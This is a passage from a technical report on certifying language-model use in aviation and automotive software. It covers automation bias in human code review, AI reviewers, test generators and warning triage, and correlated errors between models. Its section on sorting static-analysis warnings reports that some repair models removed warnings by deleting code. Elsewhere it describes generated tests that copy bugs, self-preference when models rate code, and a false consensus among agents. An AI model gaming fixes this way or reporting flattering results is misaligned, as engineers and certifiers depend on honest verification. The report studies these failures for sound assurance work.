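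Testers can estimate how often a model misses a check even if its answers vary between runs, provided that the model and its settings stay the same between the trials and the project. Replacing the model without notice undermines that estimate much more than variation between runs does.

### Which uses need a fixed model

How much either kind of change matters depends on what the team does with the output.

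| Use of the model | Must the output repeat exactly? | Must the model stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code that the team verifies and archives | No | No |
| Writes code that a qualified checker must accept | No | No, but the checker must |
| Reviews code, and engineers skip a check if it finds nothing | Helpful for investigating misses | Yes, or the team repeats the trials |
| Writes code again for every build, and nobody verifies the new version | Yes | Yes |

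Changes in a model's output cause no difficulty if the team verifies the generated code once and keeps it. As part of DO-178C's conformity review, quality staff confirm that the team can regenerate the executable program from the archived source code. If the team archives the C file that the model wrote, regenerating the program requires the compiler but not the model.

The generator's settings may still need attention. According to the FAA's comparison, DO-178C added autocode generators to its text on examining the effects of a tool's options, and changing the generator or its options calls for an impact analysis. Pothon explains that the planning requirements apply to unqualified generators too. He thinks an unqualified generator's options can matter when other tools verify its output, though he acknowledges the argument that recording them is pointless if engineers do the verifying. An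 authority may or may not treat a language model as an autocode generator, but recording the model's version and settings in the plans takes little effort.

Variation in output can also add work during maintenance. If one limit in a requirement changes from 1000 to 900, a conventional generator will usually change only the corresponding part of the code. A language model that rewrites the whole function may also rename variables and rearrange branches, so the team has to verify the whole function again. The team can avoid most of this work by asking the model to edit the archived file and rejecting changes outside the affected lines.

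Exact repetition matters most when a team treats the prompt as the source and has the model write the code again for every build. The team's tests of Monday's version don't cover Tuesday's, even if both came from the same prompt. The FAA's order kept its requirement for identical output for this case. Repeatable serving software and a frozen model could meet that requirement, but the team would also be relying on unverified generated code, which would require qualifying the generator at TQL-1 for level A software. It is far easier to archive the code and verify it once.

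If an AI reviewer's report of no problems replaces an engineer's check, the team can't verify the output instead of qualifying the tool, because such a report contains nothing to verify. For this use, a downloadable model run on the team's own computers has a clear advantage over a stronger hosted model, because the hosted model may change before the project ends.

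## Whether human reviewers catch errors in AI-written code

Verifying generated code once and archiving it works only if the verification finds the faults. A car project can use a language model without qualifying it only if the team has enough confidence in that verification to justify the highest detection grade, TD1. Static analysis and tests provide some of that confidence, but the rest usually depends on an engineer reading the code and judging whether it does what an English requirement means. If engineers often approve faulty code, the grade falls to TD2 or TD3, the model moves to TCL2 or TCL3, and the team has to qualify it.

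Aviation has no such scale, because an applicant either verifies the output or doesn't. This makes weak review harder to notice, since a signed checklist looks the same whether the reviewer studied the code for an hour or a minute.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error it produces. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, as when a reviewer approves a wrong comparison because the model wrote it. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag, as when a reviewer doesn't notice that the model left out a range check. Complacency is a closely related problem in which people stop watching a system carefully because it usually works.

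Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on automation complacency and automation bias in 2010. They found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented them. Complacency appeared mainly when people had several tasks competing for their attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who monitored an automated system while doing other work detected far fewer of its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures well in both cases.

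A busy engineer who has just approved 50 correct functions from the same model is in much the same position. Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that code adds another difficulty. People make mistakes for many reasons, such as a lapse of attention or a misapplied rule, and a colleague who thinks differently can often spot them, but a language model writes code that looks plausible even when it is wrong. Spinellis also points out that programmers working without AI have to understand unfamiliar code before they can change it, whereas a reviewer can approve a change that passed its tests while wrongly believing that they understand it. This argument applies general psychology to code review and doesn't measure how many faults reviewers miss.

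### Experiments with programmers

Kaufman and Murali (2026) made the most direct measurements in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a postcondition written by a language model. Each programmer judged ten postconditions, five correct and five incorrect. In one example, the function returned the elements that two lists had in common. The incorrect postcondition looked reasonable, but it rejected the right answer whenever the first list contained a duplicate.

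The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Explanations written by a language model didn't help overall. Programmers who saw poor explanations judged less accurately than those who saw good ones and were more confident than those who saw none.

Suppose reviewers with these rates examine postconditions of which 10% are wrong. They would accept 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the wrong ones. Review would therefore reduce the share of wrong postconditions only from 10% to about 7% of those accepted, and it would reject about a quarter of the correct ones.

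This result is a particular problem for teams that want to qualify only the checker, because they depend on people to review formal conditions like the postcondition of Add_Trim. However, the experiment tested only postconditions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and programmers may be just as bad at judging ones written by people. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites studies from before language models in which spreadsheet users were also far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one.

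Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision. Some saw simple code and others complex code, and a label attributed the revision to either a person or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label made no statistically supported difference.

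Labelling code as AI-generated can change how long people spend reviewing it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and changed the labels between participants. Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for a complex passage of 25 lines. Their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length with or without the label, which suggests that they didn't read labelled code in finer detail, although many said they were reviewing it more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the reviewers found, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

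Older experiments had mixed results. In *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 developers code from GitHub Copilot and told half of them where it came from. According to Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, knowing the source led developers to check more and improved some aspects of their performance. In an earlier experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues, 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Perry's study used an early model and examined people writing code with help rather than reviewing it independently.

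None of these experiments took place on a certified safety-critical project. Most used short Python programs and sessions of about an hour, and the participants had no legal duty to get the answer right. Aircraft and car engineers have checklists, detailed requirements and more time, which should help them. But they also review far more code, over months, and faults may be much rarer than in an experiment. The most useful comparison would be between how many real faults by models and how many real faults by people the same reviewers find, and none of the experiments made it.

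### What ordinary code inspection finds

Reviewers miss many faults in human-written code too. Steve McConnell's textbook *Code Complete* collects older industry figures in which formal inspections typically found about 60% of the defects present, and informal code reviews about 25%. Some teams did better. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes an IBM product for which inspectors found 38 defects per thousand lines and unit tests found 8. Inspection accounted for 82% of the defects found, but the number left undiscovered is unknown.

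Modern code reviews often have aims other than finding errors. Khojah and colleagues cite research in which about 15% of the changes that reviewers prompted concerned how the program worked, while most improved its structure or documentation. Serious faults also get through mandatory review in large projects. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 516 reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect and 239 defects that escaped review. The researchers collected the two groups separately, so the figures can't be combined into a detection rate.

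The 49% from Kaufman and Murali's experiment can't be compared with the 60% for formal inspections, because a participant who guessed would have been right half the time. An inspector who guessed where the faults are in a thousand lines would find almost none.

The older inspection figures show how much a detection grade can depend on the kind of review. Suppose a model's code contains 100 faults, tests find a share of them, and reviewers find a share of the rest.

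| Share of remaining faults that reviewers find | Faults left if tests find 80% | Faults left if tests find 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 60%, typical of formal inspection | 8 | 2 |
| 25%, typical of informal review | 15 | 3.75 |

ISO 26262 sets no percentage for TD1, so an assessor has to judge whether two or eight remaining faults are compatible with high confidence. TD1 would be difficult to defend in the case that leaves 15. The figures also depend on reviewers finding hard faults as often as easy ones, but the faults that survive testing are probably the hardest to see.

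### Too much trust and too little

Engineers can also err by rejecting good output. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), an SAE paper on language models in safety-critical engineering, treats both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection as risks that depend on a team's culture and psychology. Thomas and Wagner consider the models a substantial benefit to engineers, but a significant source of risk when teams use them without safeguards. They say the right safeguards depend on the possible impact of a use, how autonomously the model works, and how easily people can observe its output. Impact and observability resemble the two judgements in ISO 26262. Autonomy is a useful addition for coding agents, which may make hundreds of decisions before anyone looks at the result.

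There is some evidence that working programmers over-rely on AI. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) classified 2,013 actions by programmers and found a cognitive bias in 56% of those that involved a language model. Its figures imply a rate of about 44% for the other actions, so most of the bias was present even without a model. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, 99% of whom had at some time accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Almost any programmer could say the same of a colleague's code, so the more informative finding is that developers who reported reading carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs.

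Other surveys suggest that reviewers distrust AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they review changes by people and by AI. About 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. If they were still uncertain about a change, 19% would block it when the author was human, compared with 44% when it was AI. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents were less willing to accept an AI revision without further explanation, even when it had passed the automated checks. The drop was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour. A survey can't establish whether this caution is warranted, because that depends on how good the code was.

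In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written and human-written changes proposed in the same GitHub repositories. Among the changes that were reviewed, 8% of the AI ones and 25% of the human ones had only human reviewers. But when changes reviewed by both people and AI agents are included, people helped review about 30% of all the AI changes and 31% of all the human ones. People's comments differed more, with about 26% of those on AI changes being instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human changes.

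AI changes also seem to take more effort to review. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports a study of 3.52 million changes at one large technology company in which AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many objections that blocked approval. Reviewers may have objected more because they caught more faults or because they were more suspicious. The extra work matters because heavy workload is one of the conditions that make people complacent.

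### Whether tests can replace reading

Some programmers have concluded that they should stop reading generated code. Robert C. Martin, a well-known author on programming practice, wrote in July 2026 that he no longer read any of the code his AI agents produced. He relied on what he called "extreme constraints", including unit tests, coverage measurements and mutation testing, which makes small changes to a program to see whether a test then fails. He has since retreated from part of this method. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) at first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then decided that reading it had never been a foolproof way to know. Seemann argues that an AI-driven process only has to be better than the human one it replaces, and sees no inherent barrier to that, but doesn't claim that anyone has achieved it.

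Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, goes further, arguing that human reviewers end up approving AI code without real scrutiny, because scrutiny takes too much effort and the queue grows as generators improve. Monperrus proposes that other AI agents do most of the reviewing, but presents no new experiment. The paper keeps human approval for regulated code, where a named person must be legally accountable. But making someone accountable does not help them find faults. If reviewers approve ordinary code without real scrutiny, they may do the same with safety-critical code, such as braking software.

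Better tests can make up for some weakness in review when a team justifies its detection grade. In the table above, informal review combined with tests that find 95% of faults leaves fewer than half as many faults undetected as formal inspection combined with tests that find 80%.

Tests can't fully make up for the limits of human review. Seemann acknowledges that the most common mistake in test-driven development is failing to write a necessary test. Mutation testing would not reveal the missing lower limit in Add_Trim either, since it only changes code that exists. Somebody still has to review the tests against the requirement. An aircraft developer would also still have to meet DO-178C's objectives for source code. Seemann also argues that if a serious fault reaches the public, a court will hold the person who approved the release responsible, whether or not that person read the code.

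### What helps reviewers

The best-supported change is to have reviewers decide what they expect before they see the model's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that steps that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Participants also liked the most effective designs least. The task was about meal ingredients, so the result may not carry over fully to code. A reviewer of Add_Trim could apply this by reading the requirement and writing down the correct results at both limits before opening the file. The missing lower branch would then be obvious. The reviewer should work from the approved requirement, not the prompt.

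*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports an experiment with 78 novice programmers. Some could use an AI freely, while others had to explain its code to a second AI before they could insert it. All of them later had to repair a program without AI, and 77% of those who had used the AI freely failed, compared with 39% of those who had explained the code. The experiment tested understanding and repair by beginners, so it is only indirect evidence about experienced reviewers.

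Smaller changes should help, because complexity led participants in Singh and colleagues' study to accept more incorrect revisions. There is less evidence for any particular limit on how much code a person should review. In 2006 the tool vendor SmartBear studied about 2,500 reviews at Cisco and found that reviewers reported fewer defects per line when changes exceeded a few hundred lines and when they read quickly, but nobody knew how many defects those changes contained. Companies can also reduce reviewers' workload by not showing them unnecessary material. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes trials at Meta in which reviews took longer when reviewers saw AI-written fixes for their own comments, because they felt obliged to check those too. Showing the fixes only to the code's author removed the delay. On a safety-critical project, an independent reviewer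 would still have to check the fix after the author accepted it.

A second reviewer helps less than one would calculate by assuming that the two miss faults independently. Under that assumption, two people who each find 60% of the faults would together find 84%. But if half the faults are easy, with a 90% chance of detection by each reviewer, and half are hard, with a 30% chance, the pair finds only 75%, even though each reviewer still finds 60% on average. Reviewers may also relax because someone else is checking. In flight simulations that Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000, crews of two made automation errors as often as people working alone. Reviewers should therefore work separately and record their findings before comparing them. *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells* (2019) cites research in which changes with few reviewers more often introduced new defects, but those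 changes may have differed in other ways.

Who reviews the code may matter more than the review procedure. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* describes a study in which reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found, while changes to the process made almost no difference. But giving reviewers a specific task can help. According to *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023), telling reviewers to focus on security greatly increased their chance of finding a security defect, and also giving them a checklist brought no further improvement. A team could similarly assign one reviewer to look only for missing range checks.

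Seeded errors are faults that a team plants on purpose to test reviewers. None of the experiments on AI-written code tested whether seeding errors helps reviewers catch more faults, but research on other tasks supports the idea. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of faults as models improve and faults become rarer. Planting faults could offset this by making faults more common. Manzey and colleagues found in 2008 that people who had experienced a system's failures during training checked it more carefully afterwards, though not always carefully enough.

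Planting faults would also let the team measure how often its reviewers catch errors, a measurement that most detection grades lack. If the reviewers found all 29 of 29 planted faults, the team could conclude with 95% confidence that they find more than 90% of such faults, by the same calculation as for the range-check model's trials. The planted faults would have to resemble the model's own, perhaps by following a catalogue like Nouri's, and the team would have to plant them in copies of the code so that none could reach the product. An assessor could then compare the measured rate with the team's claim of TD1.

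## Whether AI reviewers and test writers can earn certification credit

A company that doubts its human reviewers can add an AI-assisted verifier, a language model that reviews code, writes tests or sorts a static analyser's warnings. If the model only adds findings to work that engineers still do in full, the company needs no certification credit for it. The main danger is automation bias, where engineers review less carefully because the model found nothing. The company needs credit once it relies on the model's output to skip some of that work.

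| Use | Input and output | A failure | Adds a check when | Replaces a check when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Code and its requirement in, findings or a verdict out | The model accepts faulty code | Engineers still review everything | Engineers skip code that the model accepted |
| Test generation | Code or a requirement in, test inputs and expected results out | A test passes on faulty code, or a necessary test is missing | The tests supplement the engineers' own | Nobody reviews the tests, or the team stops testing because the model reports that it has tested enough |
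| Warning triage | Warnings and code in, a class for each warning out | The model dismisses a warning about a real fault | The model only ranks the warnings | Engineers never read the dismissed warnings |

### Code review

Current models miss very few faults in short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged Python and Java programs against written requirements. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) set a similar task with hardware designs, giving each reviewer a specification and one module from 114 matched pairs of correct and faulty modules.

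Other benchmarks use changes that developers proposed in real projects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on 1,800 tasks from 100 code repositories, two of them industrial. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) checked whether agents found one known defect in each of 584 changes. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared eight models with human reviewers on 350 changes.

| Benchmark | What the models reviewed | Share of faults missed |
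|---|---|---|
| Farrag | Short programs | About 1% |
| *RTLReviewBench* | Hardware modules | At most 3.5% for 11 of 12 models |
| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Real changes, with bugs that people found before accepting them | 20.4% for the best agent |
| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Real changes, with bugs that people found only afterwards | 35.8% for the best agent |
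| *CR-Bench-v2* | Real changes | About two thirds for the best systems |
| Kumar | Real changes, with issues that human reviewers raised | 69% to 85% |

Like safety-critical review, the short-program tasks give the reviewer a written requirement for each piece of code. But the researchers labelled a program or module as faulty when it failed a set of tests, so ordinary testing would have caught those faults anyway. A safety-critical project needs reviewers mainly for faults that survive testing. The bugs that people found only after accepting a change are probably a better guide, and the best agent, which ran Claude Opus 5, missed more than a third of them. It also seldom ran the code it was reviewing.

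The share of an AI reviewer's comments that are useful is a poor substitute for a measured miss rate. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool detected only 8.1% of the known defects.

The models also reject correct code. Farrag's reviewers rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag reports that the models in the hardware benchmark rejected between 2% and 59% of correct modules. In a project with 9,800 correct functions, a 3.7% rate would produce 363 false alarms and a 59% rate would produce 5,782.

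At the ELISA workshop in June 2026, Di Miscio and Saracino defended false alarms: "better an annoying alert than an invisible defect", in the words of the ELISA Project's recap. They add that the extra review is valuable if nobody has checked the item before. Their argument is persuasive for a few hundred alarms but not for several thousand. False alarms can also lead engineers who trust them to introduce faults. Some of the fixes that Farrag's reviewers proposed for correct programs broke those programs.

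A team that measures its own AI reviewer needs a reliable answer key. Farrag found that 79 programs labelled as correct were defective, even though they had passed a first audit. The original scoring counted some valid objections as errors, so the models appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs when they also had to explain and fix the code.

### Test generation

A test consists of an input and an expected result. Coverage doesn't show whether the tests would fail if the program produced a wrong result. Engineers can estimate that with mutation testing, which makes small changes to the program. The mutation score is the share of those changes that make at least one test fail.

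Consider three tests for the repaired version of Add_Trim, which keeps a sum between −1000 and 1000:

- 600 + 600 should give 1000;
- −600 + −600 should give −1000;
- 10 + 10 should give 20.

These tests run every branch, so structural coverage is complete. If a mutation tool changes the upper comparison from "greater than 1000" to "greater than 1001", the function wrongly returns 1001 for 600 + 401, but all three tests still pass. A fourth test with a sum of 1001 would catch the change. Removing the expected results from the tests would leave coverage at 100%, but the tests could then detect little except crashes.

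A perfect mutation score is not always possible. In some programs, changing "greater than 1000" to "greater than or equal to 1000" can have no effect on any result, so no test can detect it. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) built test suites with AI-generated inputs that averaged 94.8% branch coverage and an 86.1% mutation score. They took the expected results from existing human-written programs for the same problems. A team developing new braking software has no such reference program, so it must get its expected results elsewhere.

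If a model takes a test's expected results from the code, it can copy a bug into the test. Suppose a braking function should reject readings above 200 bar, but the code uses a limit of 250. A model that reads this code may write one test that expects the function to accept 250 and another that expects it to reject 251. Both tests pass and increase coverage. They also improve the mutation score, because one of them fails if the mutation tool changes the limit to 249 or 251. Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect changes to the current behaviour, which here is wrong. When an engineer later corrects the limit to 200, the first test will fail and make the correction look like a mistake.

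Konstantinou (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing* and found that tests that models wrote after faulty code detected only 14% of the faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports a detection rate of 25% without the faulty code's influence, which is also low. It adds that developers usually judge test generators by whether the tests pass and cover the code, a standard that favors tests that copy the code's bugs.

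*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that models detected more faults when they derived expected results from a plain-language specification, but people still had to check those results. In *LESS Guidance*, Shrestha, Schlingloff and Großmann (2026) had models rewrite requirements in LESS, a restricted form of English with a fixed grammar, before generating tests. One rewritten requirement was "WHILE auto_mode IS selected THE server SHALL BE ABLE TO adjust current_pressure". They tried this on 28 requirements for a heart pump and 25 for an engine controller. Models usually produced good tests from the restricted sentences, but invented details when working directly from ordinary English. Engineers could review the rewritten requirements before any tests exist, although they would have to learn the grammar.

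A language model has no particular advantage in deciding when a team has tested enough. Conventional tools can measure coverage and mutation scores by fixed rules, and a team can qualify those tools. Engineers would still have to decide whether the tests cover every requirement.

### Sorting static-analysis warnings

Static analysers can produce more warnings than a team can read. *Taming the Violation Tsunami* (Gurvitz, Singha and colleagues, 2026) describes work at NVIDIA on version 6.17 of the Linux kernel. Coverity, a commercial analyser, reported 2,648,405 violations of MISRA rules in 2,354,139 lines of code, and most of these violations pose no risk.

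NVIDIA uses language models to sort violations into three classes. A violation is "deviated" if the code proves that it can't cause a failure. It is a "potential issue" if it might cause one, or if there is no proof that it can't. It is "unknown" if the model can't reach a conclusion, usually because it lacks context. Classifying violations as potential issues when proof is missing follows the preference for false alarms.

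One MISRA rule requires programs to use the value a function returns. The kernel breaks it 7,917 times by ignoring what its message-printing function returns, which is harmless in nearly any use. NVIDIA therefore wrote a single permit explaining why, and an ordinary text-matching program applied it to all 7,917 cases. But the same rule also exposed a serious, previously unknown vulnerability in the function memcpy_sglist. The function ignored a report that an earlier step had failed, so the kernel could leak its memory contents to ordinary programs. A tool that dismissed every violation of the rule as noise would have hidden this vulnerability.

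The method is fast enough for a large project. It sorted 584 warnings about variables that a program might read before setting in 31 minutes, using 1,749 model queries. With shortcuts, it sorted 12,010 warnings about repeated declarations in 35 seconds, using three queries.

Gurvitz and colleagues present this as work in progress and give no rate for wrongly dismissed warnings. Even a low rate could matter in a kernel with about 2.65 million violations. If one in 1,000 pointed to a real fault, a model that dismissed 5% of those 2,650 would hide about 130 faults. NVIDIA's procedure is to write and review a record for each deviation, so engineers don't depend on the model's classification alone.

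Without that review, the team would have to qualify the model even if it had already qualified the analyser, because engineers would see only the warnings the model passed on. With permits, an engineer can check one explanation and a conventional program can apply it to thousands of identical cases, so the language model that suggested the permit can remain unqualified, like a code generator whose output the team verifies.

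Some tools go further and repair the violations. *Agentic AI for a Zero-Accident Future* (Koide, Mochimaru and Sawai) describes a prototype at Woven by Toyota that resolved 81.5% of the MISRA violations in driver-assistance code. Engineers accept or reject each repair. But the share of warnings removed can be misleading. Fonseca and colleagues tested a repair tool on space software and found that some models appeared to do well because they had deleted the code. In one project, GPT-4o mini reduced the issues from 33 to 8, but test coverage fell from 96.0% to 86.5%. A team that doesn't verify the repairs would have to qualify the tool as strictly as a code generator.

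In Toyota's prototype, one AI agent writes the repair, another reviews its readability and a third checks it against the MISRA rules. All three share the same context, so a misunderstanding of the code could mislead them all.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

A common-cause error is a mistake or gap that makes both the producer and the verifier of an item go wrong. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter picks the majority result. Its supporters assumed that the programs would fail independently, so two would rarely fail on the same input.

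*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

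The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Programmers at different universities made some of the same mistakes, and even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared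 several faults with others. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the assumption of independence suggested, but not that it was useless.

The experiment compared programmers, but verifiers face much the same difficulty. A reviewer also has to work out what the code should do, and may misunderstand the same geometry the programmer did.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

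*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using 23 models in five coding agents to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

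The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in code from different companies' models.

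Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. However, more than half of all the individual failures came from a single bad program, which the other two programs in a group can easily outvote. Voting was much less effective against mistakes that programs shared, so the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

Nogueira and colleagues found the same pattern with 12 mostly older models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs failed independently, or 24% when all five came from the same model. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases such as maximum values, which are a common source of faults in safety-critical code. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so prompting one model as "writer" and then as "reviewer" probably provides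 little independence.

It is less clear whether better models will fail more independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that stronger models' coding failures overlapped less with those of other models. Their result is more relevant to writing software, but neither study included today's best models.

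### Reviews by the same model or a different one

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI review on 30 pieces of AI-generated code and text with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different company's model raised this to 56.7%. That was not significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, found, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Starting a new session, so that the reviewer didn't see the original conversation, had no significant effect by itself.

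More reviewers don't necessarily provide more independence. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw, even though some had been instructed to argue against the finding. One practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

Models may also favour their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own code changes as more correct than identical changes attributed to other models. But the effect depends on the task. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own programs to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other models preferred Claude's about 64% of the time. Once the researchers removed differences in surface style, no model significantly preferred its own code. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*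 (2026) also found little bias when a program could verify the result. A team can reduce this bias by hiding who wrote the code and standardising its style, but that won't help if the writer and reviewer misunderstand a requirement in the same way.

### How shared errors affect the result

If a share *p* of a project's functions are faulty and the verifier misses a share *m* of those, then a share *p* × *m* of all functions are faulty and still pass. With 2% of functions faulty and a 10% miss rate, that share is 0.2%, or 20 functions in a project of 10,000. If shared errors raise the miss rate to 60%, it rises to 1.2%, or 120 functions.

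The miss rate can rise this much even if the verifier shares only some of the generator's mistakes. If the verifier misses every shared fault and 10% of the others, its miss rate reaches 60% when about 56% of the generator's faults are shared. Improving the generator may not compensate. If a better generator halves the proportion of faulty functions to 1% but the verifier still misses 60% of them, 0.6% of all functions are faulty and undetected, three times as many as with the original generator and an independent verifier.

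A test that used faults unlike the generator's own would hide the problem. The verifier might miss 10% of the faults engineers planted but 60% of those the generator made. A sample of 20 of the generator's faults would be enough to reveal such a large difference, because a verifier with a 10% miss rate would miss about two of them and one with a 60% miss rate would miss about 12. The team could collect these faults from later testing and from service, although the set would never be complete because some faults would escape every check.

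### Which uses could earn credit

The grades below are based on the existing tool rules for aviation software at levels A and B, and for car software where no later step would reveal the tool's mistakes.

| What the team relies on | Aviation | Cars | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI findings or ranked warnings, in addition to full human work | No qualification | TCL1 if the human work catches the tool's errors | Usable now |
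| A clean AI review in place of one narrow check | TQL-5 | TCL3 | Plausible with a measured miss rate |
| The same review, also used to justify dropping tests | TQL-4 | TCL3 | Poor for a general model |
| AI-written tests that nobody reviews | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if they also justify dropping another check | TCL3 | Poor unless the expected results come from an independent source |
| Dismissed warnings that nobody reads | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if they also justify dropping another check | TCL3 | Plausible for a few well-defined kinds of warning |

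Narrow code review is the strongest candidate because a team can define the fault, collect examples and compare the model with its engineers. Warning triage has the same advantages if the team limits it to one rule and one kind of code, such as ignored return values from functions on an approved list. But a conventional program may be able to do a task that narrow, and it would be easier to qualify.

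Test generation is a weaker candidate because each new function needs new expected results, and no finite list of known faults can show that the model will get them right. A team can avoid this problem by taking the expected results from an executable specification and letting the model choose only the inputs. Poorly chosen inputs could still miss faults, but conventional tools would measure the coverage and engineers would check that the tests address every requirement.

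### What independence would require

Using a different model from a different company is a reasonable start, but the experiments suggest that it removes only some of the shared errors. The verifier also needs a separate source of information. Like a human reviewer, it should work from the approved requirement, not from the prompt, the writer's explanation or expected results derived from the code. Song tried withholding the requirements from reviewers as well, which slightly improved the weaker models' results. A reviewer of safety-critical code can't work that way, because it has to judge whether the code meets the requirement.

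If a requirement is ambiguous, separate models may misread it in the same way. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a passage that did not make clear how to measure an angle. To find ambiguous requirements, a team could have several models interpret each one, and have an engineer clarify it wherever the interpretations differ before anyone writes code. The models might all give the same wrong interpretation, so agreement would prove little.

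Checks that don't rely on a language model's judgement provide stronger independence than a second language model's review. Running the code on a case with a known answer would have exposed the circle mistake, whichever model had reviewed it. A proof could have exposed it too, if an engineer had specified the smallest circle correctly. For the remaining judgements, the team would have to measure how often the verifier misses faults the writer model makes, and repeat the measurement whenever either model is replaced.

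## What a passed check leaves unproved

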